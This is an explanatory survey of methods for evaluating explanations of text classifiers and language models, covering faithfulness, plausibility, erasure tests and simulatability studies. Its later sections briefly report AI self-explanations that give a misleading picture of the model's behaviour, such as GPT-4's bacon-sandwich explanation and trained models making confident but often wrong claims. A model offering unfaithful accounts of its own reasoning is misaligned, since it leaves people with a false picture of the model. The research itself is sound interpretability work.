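People may find an explanation convincing even when its κ is low. An annotator might mark "disappointed" in the Iran review and still accept "so short" as a good reason to call it negative. Annotators also disagree with one another. In the datasets DeYoung and colleagues checked, κ between people ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, so it would be unreasonable to expect an explanation to reach 1.

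### Separate scores for agreement and faithfulness

In their ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues apply the distinction by scoring each explanation separately for agreement with people and for faithfulness. The benchmark combines seven datasets with human rationales, covering tasks such as classifying film reviews, checking facts and interpreting reports of clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues also published a "results board", but did not choose a single score to decide the winner.

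One agreement score for highlights divides the number of words in both the highlight and the annotator's rationale by the number in either, and counts a match if the result is over 0.5. Suppose an annotator marks the six words "only disappointed that it's so short". A highlight of the last five words scores 5/6 and counts as a match. A highlight of "disappointed" alone scores only 1/6, so it doesn't match, although many readers would find it just as convincing. A more lenient score gives partial credit for each shared word. For heat-maps, the agreement score (AUPRC) is higher if the words that people marked rank above the others.

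The faithfulness scores come from erasure tests. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the words the explanation marks as important are deleted, and sufficiency measures how much it loses when only those words remain. Both use the model's predicted label, right or wrong, so they comply with the guideline on gold labels. One version deletes as many words as annotators marked on average in that dataset, which is questionable for a faithfulness test because the model may have used more or fewer words than people need. The results below avoid this problem by deleting fixed shares of the text, from 1% to 50%, and averaging the scores.

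The table compares heat-maps on film reviews and on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like the ones about the racing dog. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Source of heat-map | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: agreement | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
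| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On film reviews, attention agreed best with people but was the least comprehensive of the three methods, while LIME agreed least with people but was the most comprehensive. A single combined score would have hidden this difference. On e-SNLI, LIME did best on both measures. Across all seven datasets, attention agreed best with people on five but was never more comprehensive than gradients or LIME.

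In a short text where annotators mark many of the words, a random heat-map will often rank marked words highly. On a set of commonsense questions averaging 28 words or word fragments, random heat-maps scored 0.594 for agreement with the annotators, and LIME scored 0.544. An agreement score should therefore be compared with the random score on the same dataset, and agreement scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

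The human rationales also support the gold label. When a model outputs the wrong label, a convincing explanation for that label will probably agree poorly with the human rationales. This hardly affects the film-review model's scores because that model was rarely wrong. It matters more on ERASER's harder datasets, where the models made many mistakes and a low agreement score could reflect those mistakes instead of an unconvincing explanation.

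## Can people help test faithfulness without judging plausibility?

Jacovi and Goldberg say people should not judge an explanation's quality in a test of faithfulness, but they list forward simulation, where people predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, among the existing tests. These positions are compatible because researchers can check a prediction against the model's actual output but have nothing to check a judgment of quality against. Plausibility can still influence what people predict, and a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation describes how the model works.

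### Why the plausible highlight can win

Suppose people have to predict the Iran classifier's output for the review it wrongly classifies as negative. Most would correctly predict "negative" if the highlight were "disappointed". With the faithful highlight, "Iran", many would predict "positive", because a film's subject isn't an obvious reason to dislike it. The unfaithful highlight would therefore score better in forward simulation.

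Counterfactual simulation can avoid this. People see the original input, the output and the explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. If the altered review mentions Hawaii instead of Iran, people who saw "Iran" highlighted have a reason to correctly expect a different output, while people who saw "disappointed" highlighted would wrongly expect "negative" again. But if the researcher had only changed "short" to "brief", both groups would correctly expect no change, so the result depends on which alterations the researcher chooses.

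### Guessing the output from highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, compared forward simulation with erasure tests. Crowd workers read film reviews, or newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, with 10 or 20 words highlighted. They made 15,300 guesses about a neural network's output. The instructions included examples of wrong outputs so that workers would know not to label the text themselves.

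For the erasure test, Nguyen deleted words in order of their supposed importance until the network's label changed. Lower percentages are better in the first column of numbers, and higher percentages are better in the others.

| Source of highlight | Words deleted, film reviews | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 68.4% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
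| LIME, 500 altered copies | 19.7% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 altered copies | 6.6% | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Deleting one word at a time | 6.4% | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradients | 6.4% | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The two kinds of test roughly agree on which methods are better but agree less on individual texts. Nguyen correlated the share of workers who guessed correctly with another erasure score, the average fall in the network's confidence as its top ten words are deleted. The correlation was 0.367 for positive film reviews that the network labelled negative, but only 0.153 for negative reviews that it labelled correctly.

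Nguyen suggests this is because workers can guess a correct output by reading the review, whatever the highlight shows. The network's errors are a better test. When the network misclassified a positive review as negative, 35.5% of guesses were correct if the highlight showed ten random words, compared with 72.9% if it showed ten words chosen by gradients.

Even when the network makes an error, a highlight can fail because it looks odd. The network classified one negative review as positive, and the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which it had learned to associate with positive reviews. Most workers guessed wrong. They would have needed to know about the training data to understand why those names mattered.

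### Measuring what the explanation adds

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that in several earlier studies, including Nguyen's, people predicted the output for the same input that the explanation was about. Some explanations then make the task trivial. LIME, for instance, can display the probability it predicts for each label. Their own forward test had four stages:

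1. Participants study 16 inputs and the model's outputs, without explanations.
2. They predict the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The new inputs come without explanations, so the explanations can't reveal the answers. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations, although seeing the examples a second time might also improve performance. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so a participant who always guessed the true label would be right only half the time. They also ran a counterfactual test, in which the model's output changed for about half of the altered inputs.

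Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about film reviews and census records. For the census records, the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. Besides LIME, the study included Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, and a "decision boundary" method, which shows edits to the input that would change the output. A prototype model explains its output by showing a similar training example, and the composite explanation combines all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each prediction counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

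| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on census records and the prototype model in counterfactual tests had a statistically significant effect. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance even if no explanation helped. Most estimates are also uncertain by about ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

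Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predict how much an explanation helps, though they acknowledge that a relationship may exist. The lack of evidence is still a good reason not to substitute ratings for the test.

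### Explanations that give away the answer

Free-text explanations can leak the output by restating it. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. The possible answers are "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion", and the explanation is that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. An observer could choose "exhaustion" from this explanation without reading the question.

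Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking a fault, since people do it too. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time on this dataset and 97% on e-SNLI. But they want to measure what else an explanation contributes, so they divide the explanations into two groups. An explanation belongs to group 1 if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, and to group 0 otherwise. For each group *k*, containing *n*ₖ explanations, they calculate

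LASₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) · Σ [*c*(*x*, *e*) − *c*(*x*)]

Here *c*(*x*, *e*) is 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input *x* and the explanation *e*, and 0 if not. *c*(*x*) is the same for the input alone. The final score is the average of the two groups:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak. For these, the observer gets 60 right without the explanations and 76 with them, so LAS₁ is 0.20. For the other 20, the observer gets 12 right without them and 10 with them, so LAS₀ is −0.10. The observer's overall accuracy rises from 72% to 86%, but LAS, the average of LAS₁ and LAS₀, is only 0.05 because the explanations that don't leak are slightly misleading.

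The choice of measure makes a big difference to the results. On the dataset with the marathon question, Hase and colleagues compared explanations from several sources, including these three:

| Source of explanation | Observer's accuracy | LAS, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People, explaining human answers | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that writes an explanation for each possible answer before choosing | 88.5% | 10.3 |
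| A model that answers and then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 |

The last model would win on accuracy, but its explanations contributed nothing measurable beyond what they leaked.

Giving both groups equal weight has a cost. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

The observer in these experiments was a language model, and three of the researchers checked it by playing the observer themselves for 600 examples. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the answer had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the model's, but the correlation was only 0.29 for the effect of individual explanations. Crowd workers also rated the explanations' quality, but their ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

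### Predicting answers to other questions

An explanation can't leak the answer as easily if people have to predict the model's output for a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies this test, called counterfactual simulation, to free-text explanations. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a person would infer that it also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" The explanation's precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's answers. Its generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions it supports inferences about, so more varied questions give a higher score.

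People had to follow the explanation where it was relevant and use their own common sense only to fill gaps. Chen and colleagues excluded altered questions for which the explanation didn't imply any answer.

GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. From this, people would infer the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation was factually correct and coherent, but it gave people a false idea of how the model would behave.

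On general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9% for explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model explain an answer it hadn't chosen, so the test can detect very bad explanations. But they didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so the precision scores don't show how much the explanations helped.

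Chen and colleagues also had people rate the plausibility of four explanations for each input and compared the ratings with each explanation's precision. The correlation was 0.012, so people's preferences were almost no help in finding the explanation that led to better predictions. Two annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so disagreement about plausibility can't fully account for the near-zero correlation with precision.

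The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The researchers generated at most ten altered questions per explanation and couldn't use all of them, so each precision score is a rough estimate. They also defined plausibility as factual correctness and logical coherence, which isn't quite the same as how convincing an explanation is.

### Confidence rises more than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by having 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call the gain measurable, but with so few participants it could be due to chance.

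The explanations helped when they stated a rule people could apply to the altered question. In other cases, a convincing detail that didn't affect GPT-4's answer led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Plausibility can therefore affect counterfactual simulation too, but here it lowers the score.

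Language models acting as the observer benefited much more from the explanations than people did. Across the whole experiment, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A model observer is much cheaper than a human one, but these results suggest it is a poor guide to what people can learn from an explanation.

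### What a good score shows

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. They tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details, with other language models as observers. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

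NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

*A*₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanations and *A*₁ is their accuracy with them. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the best GPT-5 models, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the best Claude models from 30.2% to 28.0%. Across five model families, the substitutes produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain. The substitutes can't have described the first model's reasoning, because the models that wrote them had no access to it. They probably worked because different models tend to use similar criteria.

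Mayne and colleagues argue that the small remaining advantage comes from a model's privileged access to its own workings. That may be right, but most of a good score doesn't require that access. Hong and Roth, who used a similar test, say explicitly that they aren't claiming the explanations they studied were faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat-map illustrates the same point for forward simulation. It is unfaithful, but it shades punctuation only when the model's output is wrong, so an observer who knows whether each review is really positive can predict every output. If the model is right 80% of the time, the observer's accuracy is 20 points higher than it would be if they assumed the model was always right. Adjusting for leakage wouldn't help much, because the shaded words don't reveal the label to someone who hasn't read the review, so LAS would also be about 20 points.

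A good score therefore shows that an explanation contains useful information about a model's outputs, but that information need not describe the process that produced them. To conclude that the explanation is faithful, a researcher has to assume that matching outputs imply matching reasoning. A bad score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. The names in Nguyen's example may well have influenced the network, and a faithful printout of a model's internal numbers would score badly because it wouldn't help a human observer.

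Good scores also don't carry over reliably to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used five language models as observers, reports a less favourable result than Mayne and colleagues'. The original explanations from two Qwen models didn't improve the observers' predictions. After further training, the models gave explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with its medical suggestions.

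### Simulation and real tasks

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that simulation tasks are poor at predicting whether explanations will succeed in real use. They cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues and argue that such tasks don't capture what users need to know or how they process explanations. For example, someone who uses a model to help make decisions needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, but might predict every output correctly and still not know which ones to trust.

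In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested explanation methods on three tasks: revealing a model's behaviour, justifying its predictions and helping people investigate uncertain predictions. Different methods did well on different tasks, so a researcher who tested only one task could choose the wrong method for another.

This objection doesn't count directly against simulation as a test of faithfulness, because an explanation can be accurate without helping anyone do a task. But it weakens the argument that simulation is worth measuring for its practical value even if it can't establish faithfulness. Chen and colleagues suggested that better predictions could help people debug models or learn from them, but acknowledged that they hadn't tested either use.

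## What do faithfulness tests assume about a model?

Most tests of faithfulness look only at a model's outputs, so they depend on an assumption about how outputs relate to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the tests in use in 2020 and found three such assumptions, one about pairs of models, one about pairs of inputs, and one about the parts of a single input. They did not defend these assumptions and left it to later work to determine whether they are valid. All three are false in general, but one contains a claim that researchers can safely use.

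### Two models with the same outputs

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The phrase "if and only if" joins two claims:

- **Same reasoning, same predictions.** If two models reason in the same way, they make the same predictions. So if their predictions differ, their reasoning differs too.
- **Same predictions, same reasoning.** If two models make the same predictions, they reason in the same way.

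If two programs that don't use randomness make different predictions on the same input, their reasoning must differ, because the same steps would give the same output. But programs can make the same predictions with different reasoning. For example, one program can test whether a whole number is even by checking whether its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, while another can keep subtracting 2 until it reaches 0 or 1. They agree on every number, but for 7,318 the first checks one digit and the second does 3,659 subtractions. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by very different procedures.

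Jacovi and Goldberg draw two corollaries from the model assumption, and they need different halves of it.

One corollary is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from those of the model it explains. This corollary depends only on the safe claim. Suppose someone explains the digit program with the rule "a number is even if it ends in 2, 4, 6 or 8". The rule gives "odd" for 30 and the program gives "even", so the rule can't accurately describe the program.

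When an explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers apply this corollary by measuring how often its outputs match the original model's. A highlight has no output of its own, so researchers often use simulation instead, in which an observer uses the explanation to predict the model's output. A wrong prediction may then be the observer's mistake. Lyu and colleagues therefore think it most rigorous to derive the prediction directly from the explanation, for example by adding up importance scores and comparing the total with a threshold.

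The other corollary is that an explanation *method* is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of two models that make the same decisions. This depends on the unsafe claim that the same decisions imply the same reasoning. If that were true, at least one of the two explanations would have to be wrong. But a good method should explain the digit program and the subtraction program differently.

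For this reason, Lyu and colleagues reject implementation invariance, the principle that two models with the same outputs on all inputs must have identical explanations. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it satisfies this principle, apart from random variation in the copies it makes, and can't distinguish the digit program from the subtraction program.

They prefer a check in which researchers randomise a model's parameters and see whether the explanation changes. Randomising the parameters changes the model's predictions. By the safe claim that different predictions mean different reasoning, the reasoning has changed too, so an explanation that stays the same is suspect.

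Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate a refutation based on the model assumption with two classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to have similar outputs but different attention weights. This result is weaker evidence against attention if models with similar outputs can reason differently, because each heat-map could then be faithful to its own classifier.

### Two inputs with the same output

The prediction assumption is that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. To test a method, researchers change an input slightly, check that the output stays about the same, and compare the explanations. In an early version of this test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required similar explanations for similar inputs, whatever the outputs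 were. Lyu and colleagues point out that an explanation could fail that version because the model itself is unstable.

Even with similar outputs, the assumption can fail. Imagine a program that checks a review against these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the review contains the word "awful", output "negative".
2. If the review contains the word "boring", output "negative".
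3. Otherwise, output "positive".

The program labels "An awful, boring film" negative because of "awful". "An awfully boring film" doesn't contain the word "awful", so the program goes on to the next rule and labels the text negative because of "boring". The two texts and their outputs are nearly identical, but a faithful highlight has to move from "awful" to "boring". Under the corollary, a method that correctly moved the highlight would count as unfaithful.

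This also happens in real models. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Ju and colleagues in which models that select words before predicting gave texts with similar meanings the same label, but through different reasoning.

The assumption also fails in the other direction, because similar reasoning on similar inputs can give very different decisions when an input is close to a threshold. For example, a program that outputs "positive" for reviews with at least three words of praise counts in the same way whether it finds two or three, but it gives the two reviews opposite labels.

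For text, there is the further problem of deciding what a small change is. A researcher can make every pixel in a photo 1% brighter, and nobody will notice. There is no word that is 1% different from "good". The available substitutes all have drawbacks:

- **Synonyms.** "Good" and "fine" seem similar to a person, but Lyu and colleagues note that the model's internal representations of them may be far apart.
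- **Noise.** Researchers can add small random numbers to a word's embedding, but the result may not correspond to any word, so the model has never received anything like it.
- **Translations.** Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared a model's explanations of English texts with its explanations of the same texts in other languages, after matching up the words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that a model may rely on different misleading patterns in each language, and faithful explanations would then differ.

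If an explanation changes under a stability test, researchers can't tell whether the explanation is unfaithful or the model's reasoning changed. Lyu and colleagues therefore advise against using stability to measure faithfulness, though they think stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

### Deleting the important words

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Its corollary is that heat-maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. A heat-map gives each word one number, which can fully describe the word's contribution only if that contribution doesn't depend on which other words are present. Jacovi and Goldberg say they "do not necessarily endorse" this assumption and that other researchers have been right to question it.

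Erasure tests rely on this assumption. Besides deleting the highest-scoring words, researchers can delete the lowest-scoring ones, which should hardly change the output. For the two erasure scores in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues used these formulas:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *h*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*h* alone)

Here *x* is the text, *h* is the highlight, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the label it predicted for the full text. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness but *low* sufficiency, because the model should be nearly as confident with only the highlighted words. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident after losing part of the text.

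Suppose a classifier labels the review "A dull and tedious film" negative, and either "dull" or "tedious" alone is enough for that label. It gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 with both words, 0.94 with only one, and 0.10 with neither. No other word affects the output.

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 |
| "dull" and "tedious" | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |

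A score of 0.01 for the highlight "dull" is excellent for sufficiency but terrible for comprehensiveness. Deleting "dull" barely lowers the predicted probability because "tedious" is still there. If the two words contributed independently, deleting both would lower the probability by 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but it falls by 0.85.

There is a simple way to spot this problem. If every word added its own fixed amount to the probability, comprehensiveness would be the total for the highlighted words and sufficiency would be the total for all the others. Together they would equal the fall in probability from deleting the whole text:

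comprehensiveness + sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(no words)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.85, but the two scores for "dull" add up to 0.02. A gap this large shows that the words don't contribute independently.

It also leaves no good heat-map for this review. Scoring each word by the effect of deleting it gives both words 0.01, as if neither mattered. Shapley values give each word 0.425, the average of the 0.84 it contributes when added first and the 0.01 it contributes when added second. These scores add up to the right total, but a reader might conclude that deleting "dull" would lower the probability by 0.425. Two numbers can't express the accurate explanation, which is that either word was enough.

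*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) acknowledges a related difficulty with image classifiers: covering part of a picture tests an explanation only if the evidence occupies an area that researchers can separate from the rest. A cat's body and its stripes occupy much the same pixels, so covering one covers the other.

Erasure scores also depend on how many words of a heat-map the evaluator chooses to delete, which has nothing to do with the model. Zaman and Belinkov call this choice tricky when there are no human rationales to suggest a length, and they note that scores from datasets with different lengths aren't comparable. DeYoung and colleagues instead average over several lengths.

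Sun also uses the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but counts whether the label changes. If deleting the highlighted words lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40 by DeYoung and colleagues' formula but zero by Sun's, because the label is still "negative". For sufficiency, Sun counts the cases where the highlighted words alone give the same label, so a higher score is better, whereas a lower score is better in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

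Lyu and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that an erasure test treats one kind of explanation as the truth. Scoring a highlight by what happens when its words are removed assumes that importance means the effect of deletion. This probably favours methods that delete words themselves, such as LIME, which usually had the best comprehensiveness scores on ERASER. LIME may be more faithful, but the test is too similar to the method to show whether it is.

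### Texts that nobody would write

If a researcher deletes "dull" and "tedious" from the example review, the classifier receives "A and film", which is probably unlike anything it saw in training. Its confidence could then fall because two informative words are missing or because the remaining text is strange. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) describes the same ambiguity for models that write text. Lyu and colleagues think the problem is worse for language than for images, because removing a word can make a sentence meaningless, while removing a pixel almost never changes what a picture shows.

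Models can also be too confident about strange texts. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left, which made no sense to people, but the model was no less confident. People were less accurate when shown these shortened texts than when shown the full ones.

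A meaningless fragment would get an excellent sufficiency score if the model stayed confident in its prediction. But that confidence is poor evidence about which words the model relied on in the full sentence. Feng and colleagues attribute this confidence to models that can't lower it on inputs that don't belong to any label.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the usual objection that removing words creates unfamiliar inputs needed a better argument. They point out that a particular trained model's confidence fell because words were removed and this is how that model responds to their removal. Asking how it would have responded if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model.

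Their own argument is that a model's response to masked input can depend partly on chance. Suppose developers train a classifier to label single words as positive or negative, and researchers then test a highlight by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. Every score now depends on the classifier's output when the mask symbol is its only input. That symbol never appeared in training, so the output depends largely on things like the random numbers the classifier started with. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but this one would partly reflect chance.

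Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They removed the same randomly chosen words each way, between 20% and 80% of the text, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Because the missing information was the same each time, differences in accuracy come from how the words were removed. Replacing words with the mask symbol, or blocking the model's attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting the words, as DeYoung and colleagues do, gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than blocking attention. Replacing the words' embeddings with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask symbol.

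They also tried to make the strange inputs familiar by adding a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The special training also changed the erasure scores. Hase and colleagues had a program try many random highlights for each text and keep the one with the best score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average comprehensiveness of these highlights was 55.78 points for ordinary classifiers and 31.62 for the specially trained ones. On a set of sentence pairs, sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.54 to 15.38. They conclude that strange inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to one extreme or the other, and therefore easier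 to get a good score.

Part of the difference may instead arise because a classifier trained to label texts with half or more of the words missing learns to use whatever evidence is left. It might learn that "tedious" is enough without "dull", and comprehensiveness would then fall even if the strangeness of the incomplete texts had never mattered. The experiment still shows that the scores depend heavily on how the developers prepared the model for missing words. Only people who can train the model can use this remedy, and applying it to a finished classifier would change the classifier they want to explain.

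Other researchers have tried different remedies:

- **Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues removed the supposedly important parts from the training images as well as the test images, then trained the model again. Image classifiers still reached decent accuracy after losing 90% of each input, which suggests that strangeness caused much of the fall in earlier tests. But the retrained model isn't the one that needed explaining. Retraining also can't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from redundant data. If "dull" disappears from every review, the new classifier can learn to use "tedious", and its accuracy will hardly fall even if the old classifier relied on "dull".
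- **Visible gaps.** *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) replaces missing words with a marker reading "redacted" and tells the language model that the text may contain such markers. It also lets the model answer "unknown". This is a neat solution for models that can follow instructions, though it relies on the model handling the markers sensibly.
- **Partial removal.** *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) keeps every word but randomly removes some of the numbers in its embedding. To test comprehensiveness, it removes more from the words with higher importance scores, and to test sufficiency, it removes less from them. The sentence keeps its length and order, but an embedding with holes in it is also something the model may never have received.

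### When the measures disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave conflicting results for the highlight "dull" in the invented review, and they also conflict on real data. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for film reviews, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness, but attention did better on sufficiency (0.097 versus 0.112, where lower is better). On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, attention did slightly better than random scores on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency (0.583 versus 0.487).

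Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank explanations of the very same output in opposite orders. Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they consider infidelity, which measures how badly a heat-map's scores predict the effect of changing the input. In the version they use for the proof, it changes one part at a time:

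infidelity = the average of (the part's score − the actual fall in the model's output)²

The proof is a single example, adapted here to use words as the parts. A text has four words, A, B, C and D, and the model's output for it is 20. Deleting only A lowers the output by 12, and deleting only B, C or D lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The output is 1 with only A and B left, 7 with only B and C, 6 with only C and D, and 5 with only A and D. The example compares three heat-maps as explanations of the output, and each heat-map's top two words are its highlight.

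| Scores for A, B, C, D | Highlight | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each heat-map is the best on one measure. The one with scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly matches the effects of deleting one word, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B on their own produce an output of only 1, so this heat-map has the worst sufficiency of the three. A is valuable only alongside other words. The model doesn't have to be strange for this to happen, since adding a word never lowers its output.

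Part of this disagreement would disappear if the linearity assumption held. Each word would then add a fixed amount, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency would add to the same total for a given text, and the highlight with the highest comprehensiveness would also have the lowest sufficiency. Infidelity could still give a different ranking, because it depends on the size of a heat-map's scores and not only on which words score highest.

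Shanklin and colleagues propose that anyone evaluating faithfulness should specify three things:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the model receives.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results from all the comparisons into one score.

Comprehensiveness compares the model's output on the full text with its output on the text without the highlight, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency compares the full text with the highlight alone, and a small fall counts in the explanation's favour. Each measure makes a single comparison unless researchers test several highlight lengths and average the results. Infidelity, by contrast, uses altered inputs that don't depend on the explanation. It favours explanations that accurately predict the change in output, and its score is an average.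 Shanklin and colleagues describe eight published measures in this way and show that their descriptions preserve each measure's ranking of explanations.

They argue that the measures disagree because a highlight can be interpreted in more than one way. In the invented case, highlighting "dull" could mean that the word alone would have been enough for a negative verdict, which is true and is what sufficiency tests. It could also mean that the verdict depended on the word, which is false and is what comprehensiveness tests. So the two scores can disagree even if neither measure is defective. The researcher has to decide how people will interpret the explanation and justify that decision for the setting.

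Their main case is consumer credit. American lenders must state the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's score among the factors behind it. The lender's notice would list the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2 each for short history and heavy use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting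 late payments or inquiries would. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, as with "dull" and "tedious". Shanklin and colleagues don't claim to have a rule that works for both cases, but they do think the setting determines whom to compare the applicant with. Since the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant, they favour a comparison with an approved applicant who only just qualified over one with an excellent record.

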